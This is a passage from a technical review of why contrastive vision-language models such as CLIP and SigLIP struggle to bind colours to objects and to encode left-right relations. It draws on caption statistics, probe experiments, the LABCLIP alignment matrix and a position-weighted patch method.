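The small model bound colours no better than chance with realistic data, but was right 94.7% of the time with favourable data. The larger model was always right with favourable data. The number of attributes and the saliency bias mattered most. Either one alone could bring colour binding close to chance when everything else was favourable.

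Captions that mention too few attributes hurt binding, because a caption such as "3 and 5" contains no attributes to bind to the digits. If captions average 0.57 attributes per object and mention all six attributes equally often, they give the colour of only about one digit in ten.

Accuracy fell again when captions gave more than about 3.5 attributes per object. Gurung and colleagues suspect that long lists of attributes make every caption unique, so that a bag of concepts is enough to identify it. A count of the possible scenes with two different digits supports this. If captions give only the digits and their colours, and the two colours differ, 1,890 scenes are possible, and a batch of 16 contains a given scene's colour-swapped twin about once in 126 batches. If captions give all six attributes, 11.4 million scenes are possible, and the exact twin appears about once in 760,000 batches.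 More detailed captions may therefore fail to help for the same reason that larger worlds do. *SuperCLIP* (2025) likewise found that richer captions alone do not necessarily improve contrastive training and can make it worse.

Saliency bias gives the model another shortcut. If captions reliably describe the central digit, the model can match most pictures to their captions by recording only that digit's attributes, so it doesn't need to bind attributes to objects. Accuracy was very low when more than 75% of the pictures had a salient object, and the researchers found such an object in about 90% of the real images they examined.

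This also suggests why larger batches and swapped captions were not enough. A larger batch adds captions, but few can be swaps of one another if few mention attributes. A program that swaps attributes also needs captions that mention them. Neither method corrects the captions' bias towards the salient object. Gurung and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that a larger batch and model don't enable binding on realistic data. That is nearly true of colour, but accuracy on rotation rose from 50.9% to 74.0%.

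### From digits to photographs

These results show most convincingly that two separate encoders trained with the ordinary contrastive loss can learn near-perfect binding for two objects, at least when the only objects are ten digits. The models showed the same trends on held-out combinations, such as a red 3, so they had not just memorised each combination.

The results are weaker evidence of how much each property matters in web-scale training. MADMAN has a vocabulary of 33 tokens, while CLIP's has more than 49,000. Saliency in photographs depends on more than being in the centre, and the best number of attributes in MADMAN depends on having six to choose from. The realistic values come from only 100 image-text pairs, in which the researchers had to decide what counted as an object. They accept that other factors could outweigh these four in real data.

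*No Hard Negatives Required*, which shares an author with the MADMAN study, partially tests this on photographs. Its premise is that a model can match a long caption to its picture without binding, but often can't do so with a short phrase. Many pictures contain a couch and something red, but far fewer contain a red couch. The researchers therefore extracted such phrases from the captions and trained the model to match each one with its picture.

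The small world of coloured shapes shows why this could work. Of the 168 scenes, 14 contain something red and a cube but no red cube. A batch of 16 has a 73% chance of including at least one of these as a wrong match for "red cube", compared with an 8.6% chance of including the twin of a full caption. One drawback is that another 14 scenes do contain a red cube, and the loss would treat them as wrong matches too unless their own captions supplied the phrase.

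The researchers fine-tuned SigLIP on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and tested it on SugarCrepe's swaps.

| Training | Attributes swapped | Objects swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original SigLIP | 71.5% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Fine-tuning with short phrases | 78.5% | 66.5% |

The phrases improved attribute binding without any artificial swaps, as the data account predicts. But the model still got more than a fifth of the swapped attributes wrong, so the gain is much smaller than in MADMAN. Fine-tuning an existing model is a weaker test than training on better data from the start, which none of these studies did at CLIP's scale.

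### What people leave out

Another problem with spatial relations is that people seldom write them down. Kamath and colleagues, in their 2026 study of training data, attribute this to reporting bias, the tendency to leave out what seems obvious, unimportant or ambiguous. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to be relevant and clear and to give no more information than necessary. Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog". Adding "to the left of" would suggest that the position mattered, and readers might wonder whose left it was. People also tend to describe a small or movable object relative to a larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster".

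To measure how often captions state relations, the researchers searched several collections for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", then read 100 matches from each to estimate how many described a visible relation. Phrases such as "jeans under $25" did not count.

| Training data | Captions or texts with one of the phrases | Estimated share that states a visible relation |
|---|---|---|
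| LAION-2B, used for OpenCLIP | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5's training data | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Molmo's training data | 3.3% | 2.2% |

These figures understate the amount of spatial language, because the search left out words such as "above" and "behind". It also left out "on", which in LAION mostly appears in phrases such as "on sale".

People mention spatial relations more often when asked to. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 captions stated a spatial relation. With the instructions for PixMo, part of Molmo's training data, which ask for the positions of objects, 21 did. Requiring at least 50 words instead of 8, without asking for positions, also roughly doubled the share of captions that stated a relation.

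More data from the same kind of source would not change the share of captions that state relations. In tests of 32 OpenCLIP models trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-caption pairs, larger models and more data steadily reduced errors on ImageNet but not on the 412 furniture photographs from What's Up. Five models of different sizes scored between 26.0% and 30.6% on these photographs, where chance is 25%, and the small B/32 model did best. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered that model's score from 30.6% to 27.4%, which suggests that speakers of other languages also leave relations out.

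However, accuracy does not consistently rise with the frequency of spatial relations in training data. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are both generative models, and spatial relations are about twice as common in LLaVA-1.5's training data as in Molmo's. But the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model scored 37.6% on the same photographs, while two Molmo models of similar size scored 75.5% and 87.6%. Molmo also learned from object coordinates, which the phrase search did not count. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model scored 61.7%, so size can help a generative model even though it did not help OpenCLIP. The comparison did not include training a CLIP-style model on captions with more relations, so it can't establish that rarity causes the failure.

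Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because 0.1% of 2 billion captions is still about 2 million. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a low loss without learning the relations in these captions. A caption that states a relation usually names the main objects too, and those objects are often enough to match the caption to its picture.

Suppose that each of the 168 scenes in the small world comes in two mirror-image arrangements, and that one caption in 1,000 says which object is on the left. A batch of 16 that includes such a caption has a 4.4% chance of also including a picture of the same two objects the other way round. The two probabilities multiply, so only about one caption in 23,000 would require the model to tell left from right, compared with about one in 12 that would require it to bind colours.

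Yuksekgonul and colleagues' control fits this explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, CLIP still scored 50% on left and right, although Kamath and colleagues estimate that the four spatial phrases describe visible relations about 37 times as often in COCO as in LAION. "Left of" and "right of" may account for only a small part of COCO's spatial phrases, and few of those captions would have been compared in training with a picture of the same objects in the opposite arrangement.

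## Binding information that each encoder keeps but the score cannot read

Embeddings may still contain binding information even if training seldom rewards it. An image encoder computes features for a red cube in one part of the picture and for a blue sphere in another. Some information about which colour belongs to which shape may remain after pooling, even if comparing the image embedding with caption embeddings does not reveal it. Koishigarina and colleagues tested for this information with linear probes on each encoder's embeddings.

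### Reading an object's colour from one embedding

The researchers used one probe for each kind of object, on the same three sets of rendered scenes where CLIP had failed to tell a caption from its swapped version.

| Scenes | Chance | Probe on image embedding | Probe on text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 12.5% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 25% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 12.5% | 95% | 100% |

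These results are for the large L/14 model. On CLEVR images, probes on two smaller CLIP models reached 90% and 91%.

As in the caption tests, the researchers held out pairs of objects, so the probe was trained on every coloured shape it had to recognise. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it could identify a cube's colour if its training data had included no cubes of that colour.

Chance is also too low a baseline. A bag of concepts would tell the probe which colours occur in the scene, which leaves at most two to choose from. In CLEVR, the two objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight, and then the answer is certain. In the other seven, the probe would have to guess between two colours. Its expected accuracy is

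$$\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 56\%.$$

The 96% on image embeddings is far above this too, so a bag of concepts can't account for it.

A probe can also beat such a baseline by using a cue unrelated to binding. In PUG:SPAR, a probe could work out an animal's colour from its position, so the 95% on PUG:SPARE is more trustworthy. The same problem affects probes on the patch grid. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) trained a probe to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) noted that two patches from one object usually lie close together, so such a probe can score well just by predicting that neighbouring patches belong to the same object. It also found that the signal weakens as the patches get farther apart.

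### What a bag of concepts and an untrained encoder allow

Koishigarina and colleagues built a control to test whether a probe could extract binding from any embedding. They reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to report which colours occur in a scene, but not which object has which colour. Probes on the resulting CLEVR embeddings were 66% accurate for images and 85% for text, compared with 96% and 100% for the original CLIP.

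The control supports the paper's conclusion for images, but it isn't a pure bag of concepts, since both of its scores exceed 56%. Training an encoder to report colours doesn't require it to bind them, but doesn't force it to discard the pairings either. The text control in particular seems to have kept a good deal of binding information that its training didn't require.

Untrained encoders also keep some binding information. Uselis and colleagues trained probes to identify the coloured objects in a scene, counting a scene as correct only if every object present scored higher than every absent one. With CLIP's trained encoders, the probes succeeded on 96% of images and 100% of texts. With the same encoders at their random starting weights, they still succeeded on 71% of images and 60% of texts. A random network mixes its inputs in a complicated way, so different scenes get different vectors,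 and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which two hidden quantities passed through an untrained network. A linear probe recovered both almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. High probe accuracy can therefore mean that a quantity dominates the representation, or only that it survives among many other directions that vary much more. CLIP's probe scores show that binding information is available in two-object scenes, but they reveal little about how large a part it plays in the embedding. That matters for the native score, which adds up contributions from every direction.

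### Crowded scenes

Koishigarina and colleagues tested the probes on CLEVR scenes with two to ten objects. As the number of objects grew, accuracy on image embeddings fell from about 90% to about 60%, while accuracy on text embeddings stayed above 80%. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring, because a crowded scene can contain several cubes and the cube probe's answer counted only if it named all their colours. The researchers suggest that text is easier because each object has its own words, while an image encoder has to separate objects whose pixels overlap.

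They also returned to conjunctive search, the task of finding one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, where CLIP's native score was at chance. They trained a linear classifier on the image embeddings, using 800 pictures for each number of objects, and tested it on 100 others. It was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. With 100 test pictures, each result could be off by about eight points, but even then accuracy would be well above the chance level of 50%. A classifier trained on the embeddings of an untrained CLIP encoder stayed at chance, so here, unlike in the two-object scenes, the information must come from CLIP's training.

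Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the embedding must bind "red" to "sphere", because adding a red sphere to a picture of green spheres and red cubes introduces no new concept. This rules out an embedding that records only which concepts are present, but not one that also counts them. The original picture has as many spheres as green things, and the red sphere makes the spheres outnumber the green things by one. A linear classifier could detect this by subtracting one count from the other, without knowing which object has which colour. With 35 objects, the counts would have to be very exact, so this explanation may well be wrong, but the experiment doesn't exclude it.

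A later experiment does keep the number of objects of each colour and each shape fixed. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) placed one small target, a circle or upright triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other shapes, then made a second version of each scene by swapping the target's colour or shape with another object's. A classifier had to identify the target correctly in both versions; guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

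The experiment used a frozen SigLIP encoder. Classifiers that received one vector for the whole picture were almost perfect when the target was alone, but at most 3.5% accurate on the crowded pairs. A classifier that could weight the patches before combining them reached 93.5%. The patch grid therefore still contained the pairing of colour and shape, while the single vector had either lost it or kept it in a form the classifiers couldn't use. The target was 14 pixels wide in a 384 by 384 picture, so this test is harder than one with CLEVR's large objects. It also used a different model, and doesn't show that CLIP's conjunctive search relied on counting.

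Huang and colleagues measured how much binding information a representation contains, as a share of the information needed to tell which objects are present once the colours and shapes are known. For CLIP L/14, the share was 68.1% on CLEVR and 47.7% on flat scenes with seven colours and seven shapes. Their probes used the class token and the average of the patch vectors, which is more information than CLIP's score uses.

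In scenes of 18 objects, a linear probe on the class token of DINOv2, which was trained without captions, recovered 0.8% of the binding information. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of entries in the vector, recovered 37.9%, and a deep network recovered 42.4%. A probe that could choose among patches in the full patch grid recovered 94.1%.

The native score, like a linear probe, can only take a weighted sum of the image embedding's entries. If only a quadratic probe can extract a pairing from the image embedding, no caption embedding can extract it, so training the text encoder better wouldn't help. The DINOv2 result suggests that the 96% for two objects is close to a best case, though it doesn't prove that any pairings in CLIP require a quadratic probe.

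### Lining up the two encoders

If both embeddings contain the pairing in scenes of two objects, the score may not reflect it because the encoders store it in different directions, as Koishigarina and colleagues propose. To illustrate this, we can extend the earlier example, which had one entry each for red, blue, green, cube, sphere and cylinder, with two more entries. Suppose the image encoder uses the seventh entry for binding, with 1 for a red cube and a blue sphere and −1 for the swapped colours, while the text encoder uses the eighth entry the same way.

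picture of a red cube and a blue sphere = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0)

"a red cube and a blue sphere" = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1)

"a blue cube and a red sphere" = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1)

A probe on either encoder can read the binding perfectly from a single entry, which is the seventh for the picture and the eighth for the captions. Each encoder has a 0 in the entry where the other stores the binding, so the binding adds nothing to the dot product and both captions score 4. If we move the captions' eighth entry into the seventh place, the right caption scores 5 and the swapped one 3.

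LABCLIP (Linear Attribute Binding CLIP), the researchers' method, learns such a rearrangement. It multiplies the text embedding by a matrix A before comparing it with the image embedding:

$$s_A(x,y)=x\cdot(Ay).$$

Both encoders stay frozen. For CLIP L/14, A is a 768 × 768 matrix with about 590,000 weights, compared with the model's 428 million. It starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged, and the researchers then train it with the contrastive loss. In the standard version, every batch also includes copies of the captions with their attributes swapped. The image embeddings don't change, so a search engine could keep the ones it has stored.

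The table compares this with training A on ordinary batches and with fine-tuning both encoders on swapped captions. The rendered-scene tests use CLIP L/14. The photograph tests use the smaller B/32, with COCO captions for training and NegCLIP as the fine-tuned model.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP, ordinary batches | LABCLIP, with swapped captions | Fine-tuned encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, caption against swap | 58% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
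| PUG:SPAR, caption against swap | 53% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE, caption against swap | 50% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 59% | 82% | 81% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 69% | 74% | 75% |

On the rendered scenes, a single matrix, A, recovers nearly everything that fine-tuning does. A acts only on the caption's side and is the same for every picture, so it can't supply information that the image embedding lacks. The pairing must therefore already be in both embeddings, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

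Koishigarina and colleagues also compared the weights of the image probes with those of the text probes. If both encoders stored binding in the same directions, the weights would be similar, but their cosine similarity was only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. When the researchers trained new text probes on text embeddings multiplied by A, the similarity rose to 0.75 and 0.65. This fits the idea that the encoders store binding in different directions, although some increase was likely anyway because training A rewards agreement between the embeddings.

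LABCLIP did just as well on CLEVR without artificial swaps. CLEVR's two-object captions describe almost exactly the 168 scenes from the previous section, plus 24 in which both objects have the same colour, so ordinary batches often contain both a scene and its swapped version.

On ARO's photographs, LABCLIP gained one point on attributes and lost four on relations when trained without swapped captions. With them, it gained 6 and 19. These gains should not all be credited to better binding, because ARO's false captions are often implausible. If all image embeddings have some part m in common, the new score includes the term m·(Ay), which depends only on the caption. Training can adjust A so that this term lowers the score of oddly worded captions, whatever the picture shows. SugarCrepe's balanced swaps leave less room for this effect. On that benchmark, LABCLIP gained 7 points without swapped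 captions and 12 with them, so more than half of the 12-point gain came from further training on COCO captions, as it had with NegCLIP.

LABCLIP also makes CLIP worse at ordinary classification. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46% after training on COCO, and to 51% after training on the web captions of CC3M, though the researchers describe the loss as slight. With NegCLIP, which trains all of CLIP's weights, it fell only to 53%. LABCLIP applies the same matrix to every caption, and changes that help with swapped attributes evidently disturb some of the directions that distinguish one kind of object from another. Better binding also didn't help the model tell left from right, and accuracy on What's Up stayed at 31%.

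### A scene as a sum of objects

The probes and LABCLIP show that the pairing is available but not how an embedding represents it. Uselis and colleagues found that a scene's embedding is roughly the sum of one vector per object. They estimated the vector for "red cube" by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain a red cube. They then added the vectors of the two objects in each scene and compared the sum with the scene's real embedding. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation between embeddings that the sums account for, where 1 would be a perfect match.

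| Embeddings | R² with one vector per object | R² with one vector per object and position |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| CLIP images, CLEVR | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CLIP images, PUG:SPARE | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Untrained text encoder | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Untrained image encoder, PUG:SPARE | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A sum of objects can bind even though a sum of concepts can't, provided that the vector for "red cube" is more than the vector for red plus the vector for cube. We can write an object's vector as a colour part, a shape part and a remainder that belongs to the particular combination:

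$$u(\text{colour},\text{shape})=a(\text{colour})+b(\text{shape})+r(\text{colour},\text{shape}).$$

Now subtract the sum for a blue cube and a red sphere from the sum for a red cube and a blue sphere. All the colour and shape parts cancel, which leaves

$$r(\text{red},\text{cube})+r(\text{blue},\text{sphere})-r(\text{blue},\text{cube})-r(\text{red},\text{sphere}).$$

Everything that distinguishes the two scenes is in the remainders. If they were all zero, the embedding would be a bag of concepts.

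On PUG:SPARE, sums of concept vectors, with separate vectors for each position, reached an R² of 0.71 for image embeddings, compared with 0.84 for sums of object vectors. For text, the figures were 0.84 and 0.92. The combinations of concepts therefore account for only an additional 13 percentage points of the variation for images and 8 for text. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a linear probe can find a quantity even when, as here, it makes up only a modest part of the representation.

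Uselis and colleagues checked this by subtracting vectors from the image embeddings. Subtracting the concept vectors lowered the probes' accuracy at recognising concepts from 94% to 5%, but at recognising objects only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors lowered both accuracies to 2% or less, while subtracting the vectors of objects that weren't in the scene lowered them only slightly. The probes thus rely on the vectors of the objects in the scene, including the part that colours and shapes alone don't explain.

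The sum can also be edited to swap one object for another. To turn the embedding of a red cube and a blue sphere into that of a green cube and a blue sphere, the researchers subtracted the vector for "red cube" and added the one for "green cube". They then searched the embeddings of all real scenes for the closest match. On CLEVR images, the closest match was the intended scene essentially every time, and 97% of the time when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects.

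The edits worked much less well when the two objects shared a colour or shape, as with a red cube and a red sphere. The search then found the intended scene in 38% of cases for CLIP B/32 and only 10% for the larger L/14. The researchers suggest that the two objects' vectors overlap, so removing one also damages the other. A sum of independent object vectors therefore approximates a scene well only when its objects are clearly different.

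The approximation extends somewhat beyond two simple shapes. With three objects in CLEVR scenes, R² was 0.72. Uselis and colleagues used an image generator to make 625 realistic pictures of pairs such as a striped mug and a floral vase. Searching all 625 with an edited embedding found the intended picture in 68% of cases.

Combining object embeddings from one encoder doesn't make the result useful for matching with the other encoder's embeddings. Prakash and colleagues encoded the objects of CLEVR-like scenes one at a time as short phrases, such as "large red rubber sphere". On their own, these text embeddings found matching attributes almost perfectly. But when they averaged a scene's phrase embeddings into a single query, the right image appeared among the first ten results in 9.4% of searches, compared with 23% for ordinary CLIP.

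### An irregular rule for making objects

An encoder could produce the remainders by a regular rule, such as multiplying each entry of a colour vector by the matching entry of a shape vector. It would then have a sensible vector for a green cube even if it had never processed one. Or it could have an unrelated remainder for each combination, so that the one for a green cube can't be worked out from the others.

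To find out which description fits CLIP better, Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate its encoders. Each network received only a list of the colours and shapes of two objects and had to predict CLIP's embedding of the scene. The researchers kept some objects out of the training scenes and tested the networks on scenes containing only those objects. They then applied probes trained on real CLIP embeddings to the predicted ones. If CLIP followed a simple rule, the networks should have been able to learn it from the objects in the training scenes.

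| Encoder that the network imitates | Concepts recognised in unseen objects | Unseen objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, images | 97% | 17% |
| CLIP B/32, text | 100% | 21% |
| DINOv2, images | 100% | 10% |

These are the best results from networks of many sizes, trained on between 10% and 90% of the objects. Even 17% may not reflect any binding, because a probe that ranked combinations at random would score about the same. Two objects with different colours and shapes allow four colour-shape combinations, two real and two swapped, and a random ranking puts the real ones in the top two places one time in six. Two other kinds of learning algorithm, both based on decision trees, did no better, and neither did a formula that multiplied concept vectors.

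These methods didn't find a simple rule, but one may still exist. Uselis and colleagues note that any measure of complexity depends on the methods used. The rendered scenes also offer few examples to learn from, with just 24 coloured shapes in CLEVR. But the results were almost as bad in the text test, which had 400 possible objects. The same kind of network could imitate models that the researchers had trained from scratch to bind, so the method can detect a regular rule when there is one.

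An irregular rule would make it hard to align two encoders on new combinations, because training aligns them only on the objects in its pictures and captions. If both encoders build objects by a simple rule, aligning the rules on familiar objects will align them on new ones too. But if each encoder has a separate entry for every combination, aligning them on "red cube" and "green sphere" does not align them on "green cube", and they may give it unrelated remainders. The parts of their vectors that represent something green and a cube would still match, because those parts follow a regular pattern.

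LABCLIP's results fit this explanation. On CLEVR, the matrix only has to translate 24 object vectors from the text encoder's directions to the image encoder's. In a space of 768 dimensions, a single matrix can send 24 independent vectors to any 24 targets. Since scene vectors are roughly sums of object vectors, the matrix will also work for new pairs of those objects. But it has no basis for translating an object that was missing from its training.

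Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP on the two-object scenes from *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, which leave some colour-shape combinations, such as the green cube, out of training. LABCLIP chose the right label for 1.29% of the held-out objects. When the same scenes were reshuffled so that every combination appeared in training, its accuracy rose to 94.3%. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of irregularity, because 1.29% is far below the 20% expected from guessing. A bias toward labels that were correct in training, which also caused errors in the fine-tuned CLIP on this benchmark, would lower the score this way even if the encoders' representations of the new objects partly matched.

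Irregularity also can't explain why CLIP fails on combinations that appear often in its training data. Red cubes and blue spheres are not rare in 400 million captioned images. Even if each encoder stored them as separate entries, like a dictionary, the entries could be matched across the two encoders, as LABCLIP does with a little training. For familiar objects, the better explanation is that ordinary training batches seldom reward such a match. Irregularity does explain why matching some combinations wouldn't fix the rest.

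## Where left and right are lost between the image patches and the score

Linear probes can read the colour of a cube from an image embedding even when the native score gets it wrong. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou looked for left and right in a similar way in ten image encoders, including OpenAI's CLIP, several OpenCLIP models and three sizes of SigLIP 2. They distinguish two possible failures. In an access failure, the image embedding encodes whether the relation is left or right, but no caption's embedding points in a direction that recovers this information. In a pooling failure, the patch grid encodes it but the image embedding does not. They report an access failure on simple photographs and, with weaker evidence, a pooling failure on artificial pictures in which two objects trade places.

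### What changes in a mirror image

Mirroring a picture swaps left and right but keeps the same objects and colours. Let x be the embedding of a picture and x′ the embedding of its mirror image. The researchers split x into two parts:

$$x^{+}=\tfrac12(x+x'),\qquad x^{-}=\tfrac12(x-x').$$

For example, if x = (0.9, 0.4) and x′ = (0.9, −0.2), then x⁺ = (0.9, 0.1) and x⁻ = (0, 0.3). The picture's embedding is x⁺ + x⁻ and the mirror image's is x⁺ − x⁻, so mirroring leaves x⁺ unchanged and flips the sign of x⁻.

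A linear probe and the native score both compute a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. With weights w, the results for a picture and its mirror image differ by

$$w\cdot x-w\cdot x'=2\,w\cdot x^{-}.$$

The x⁺ part has dropped out, so a linear reader can tell a picture from its mirror image only through x⁻.

The researchers trained probes on the 206 left/right furniture photographs from What's Up and tested them on object pairs that were not in the training data. Probes on x⁻ were 77% to 99% accurate, depending on the encoder. Probes on the whole embedding were 65% to 94% accurate, probably because x⁺ adds variation unrelated to left and right. Computing x⁻ requires encoding the mirror image too, so the lower range better describes how well left and right can be decoded from a single stored embedding. The native score averaged 50.2% on the same photographs.

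These probes may not have needed to compare two objects. The table or chair is always near the centre of the photograph, and only the smaller object moves. Knowing which side the smaller object is on is enough to get the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs that the researchers could check, and they attribute the exception to a labelling error. The embeddings therefore contain the smaller object's position, which is enough to choose the caption in this test, but the native score still fails to use it.

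### Why captions miss it

When the model compares two captions for a picture, its choice depends on the difference between their embeddings, d = y₁ − y₂. On What's Up, this difference was almost at right angles to the direction that separates "left" pictures from "right" ones, with a cosine similarity between −0.07 and 0.08 for all ten encoders.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried 22 ordinary pairs of phrasings, and the best scored 48% to 56% on new object pairs. To see whether unusual wording might produce a better direction, they then searched a million captions, choosing the best for each encoder on half of the object pairs and testing them on the other half. Nine encoders stayed near chance, with median scores between 49% and 56%.

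The exception was an OpenCLIP model with a convolutional image encoder called ConvNeXt. Its median score over 20 repetitions of the search was 68%. One of its winning captions began with the unnatural wording "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side". The result shows that a caption can be used to extract left-right information from at least one encoder.

The researchers also predicted each encoder's accuracy from the positions of its embeddings. If the embeddings of "left" and "right" pictures form two clouds of the same shape, the chance of a correct answer is

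$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cdot\Delta}{2\sqrt{d^{\top}\Sigma\,d}}\right).$$

Δ is the difference between the centres of the two clouds, Σ describes how widely the embeddings scatter around each centre, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Accuracy rises when d points in the same direction as Δ and the embeddings vary little along d. The length of d does not affect accuracy.

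For left and right, the predictions differed from the measured accuracies by an average of 1.6 percentage points, but this is a weak test because all the measured accuracies were close to 50%. For "on" and "under", where encoders differed more, the average difference was 2.2 points and the correlation between predicted and measured accuracies was 0.95. For ConvNeXt, the formula predicts 51.5% with an ordinary caption and 61.5% with the unusual one, whose direction is closer to the best possible one. With the best possible direction, the formula predicts 93.5% for left and right across encoders.

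### When two objects trade places

The researchers made 300 sets of four artificial pictures to remove the clue of a single moving object. For each set, they cut two objects, A and B, out of photographs and pasted them onto a plain background, with A to the right of B, below it, to the left of it or above it. The left and right pictures use the same two positions and differ only in the order of the objects.

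Probes on the image embeddings identified the axis, horizontal or vertical, at least 99.8% of the time, but their accuracy on left and right was only 46% to 59%. The highest score, 63% on a subset of the sets, came from an older CLIP model with a convolutional encoder. More flexible classifiers did no better on the other nine encoders. The patch grid still contained the spatial relation. A method that used the patches and the names of the two objects identified which of the four relations was shown in 81% to 99% of the pictures, where chance is 25%.

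A sum of separate object and position vectors would produce this pattern:

cube on the left, sphere on the right = cube + left + sphere + right

sphere on the left, cube on the right = sphere + left + cube + right

The two sums are equal, so they can't be used to tell which object is on the left. A vertical arrangement replaces "left" and "right" with "top" and "bottom", so the sum still distinguishes horizontal from vertical arrangements. In What's Up, a mug to the left of a table gives mug + left + table + centre. Moving the mug to the right of the table replaces "left" with "right", which changes the sum. A model can therefore pass the What's Up probe without binding objects to positions.

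Mostajabdaveh and Zhou conclude that pooling discards the polarity on the artificial pictures, but there was another problem with their probes. The probes' input included the embedding but didn't specify which object was A. Swapping the names A and B reverses the correct answer without changing the picture. Unless A differs from B in some consistent way, such as size, a probe without the names can't score above 50% on new objects, even if the embedding records exactly what is on each side.

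The researchers tested their classifiers on an artificial signal as strong as the real difference between the pictures, and the classifiers recovered it almost perfectly. But that signal had the same meaning for every pair of objects, so the test doesn't address the missing names. The embeddings of the two opposite arrangements differed by a distance of roughly 0.20 to 0.35, on a scale where vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart.

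Other evidence suggests that some information about order survives. Uselis and colleagues approximated CLIP's image embeddings with sums of object vectors, and the match was better when each object had a separate vector for each position. Part of that gain may come from having more vectors to fit. A better test of the pooling failure would be to train a probe on one fixed pair of objects, or to give the probe the objects' names.

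The same objection applies to the results on cluttered photographs, which came from Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a benchmark built on everyday photographs from COCO. The answers to its 1,224 left/right questions depend on which object the caption names first, but the probes again received only the image embedding. They scored 48% to 53%, and 48% to 54% on the most common pairs of objects. On those pairs, the method that used both the patches and the objects' names scored 72% to 75%. The patch grid clearly retains useful information, but the comparison exaggerates how much of it is lost in pooling, because the probes weren't given the objects' names.

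### A position-weighted average of the patches

That method is the spatial moment, which Mostajabdaveh and Zhou designed to recover relations without any training. An ordinary average gives every patch the same weight, wherever it is. The spatial moment multiplies each patch's vector by its horizontal position before averaging:

$$m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,p_j.$$

N is the number of patches, pⱼ is the vector of patch j, and aⱼ is its position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The method then scales m to length one. For the query "A to the left of B", the new score is

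$$s=x\cdot y+\beta\,m\cdot(y_B-y_A).$$

The first term is the native score, y_A and y_B are the text embeddings of the two objects' names, and β sets the weight of the spatial part. Another moment does the same for vertical positions.

Suppose that a picture has three patches in a row, with a cube at −1, nothing at 0 and a sphere at 1. Let "cube" be (1, 0) and "sphere" be (0, 1), for both the patches and the words. Then

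plain average = ⅓ × [(1, 0) + (0, 0) + (0, 1)] = (0.33, 0.33)

spatial moment = ⅓ × [−1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)] = (−0.33, 0.33)

Scaling the moment to length one gives (−0.71, 0.71). For "a cube to the left of a sphere", y_B − y_A is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The spatial part of the score is then 1.41 before multiplying by β. If the objects swap places, the plain average stays the same, but the spatial part becomes −1.41.

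Real patch vectors need more preparation because CLIP learned to match only the pooled vector with text. When the researchers projected CLIP's patch vectors straight into the shared space, the moment was correct on only 13% of left/right photographs, so it usually gave the opposite answer. Using each patch's contribution to the pooled embedding instead raised accuracy to 77% without retraining.

They tested the method on 118,287 COCO photographs. For each query, they compared a correct photograph with up to 20 others that contained the same two kinds of object in the opposite arrangement. The table gives the range across the ten encoders.

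| Test | Chance | Native score | With spatial moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, correct photograph beats a reversed one | 50% | 51–53% | 81–96% |
| Left/right, correct photograph first among 21 | 4.8% | 4.5–5.9% | 37–75% |
| Above/below, correct photograph beats a reversed one | 50% | 50–53% | 78–93% |
| Above/below, correct photograph first among 21 | 4.8% | 3.6–7.3% | 29–61% |

The SigLIP 2 models did best, at 94% to 96% on the first test. Storing the moments beside the ordinary embedding makes each image's entry three times as large, or about twice as large after compression. When a query contains no relation, the spatial part is zero and the ranking doesn't change.

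The test suits the method well because the correct answers depend on the centres of boxes drawn around the objects, and the moment also estimates where each object is centred. An object detector that compared box centres was about as accurate as the moment on What's Up and VSR. But the detector is much slower in a large search, because it has to look for the named objects in each picture or store all their boxes in advance.

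The test also gave the method each query's objects and relation, already separated. When a simple program had to extract these parts from ordinary sentences, average left/right accuracy fell from 87% to 63%. The program could interpret only 37% of the sentences, and the method used the native score for the rest. Photographs with several objects of the same kind were also harder, because the moment gives each name only one average position.

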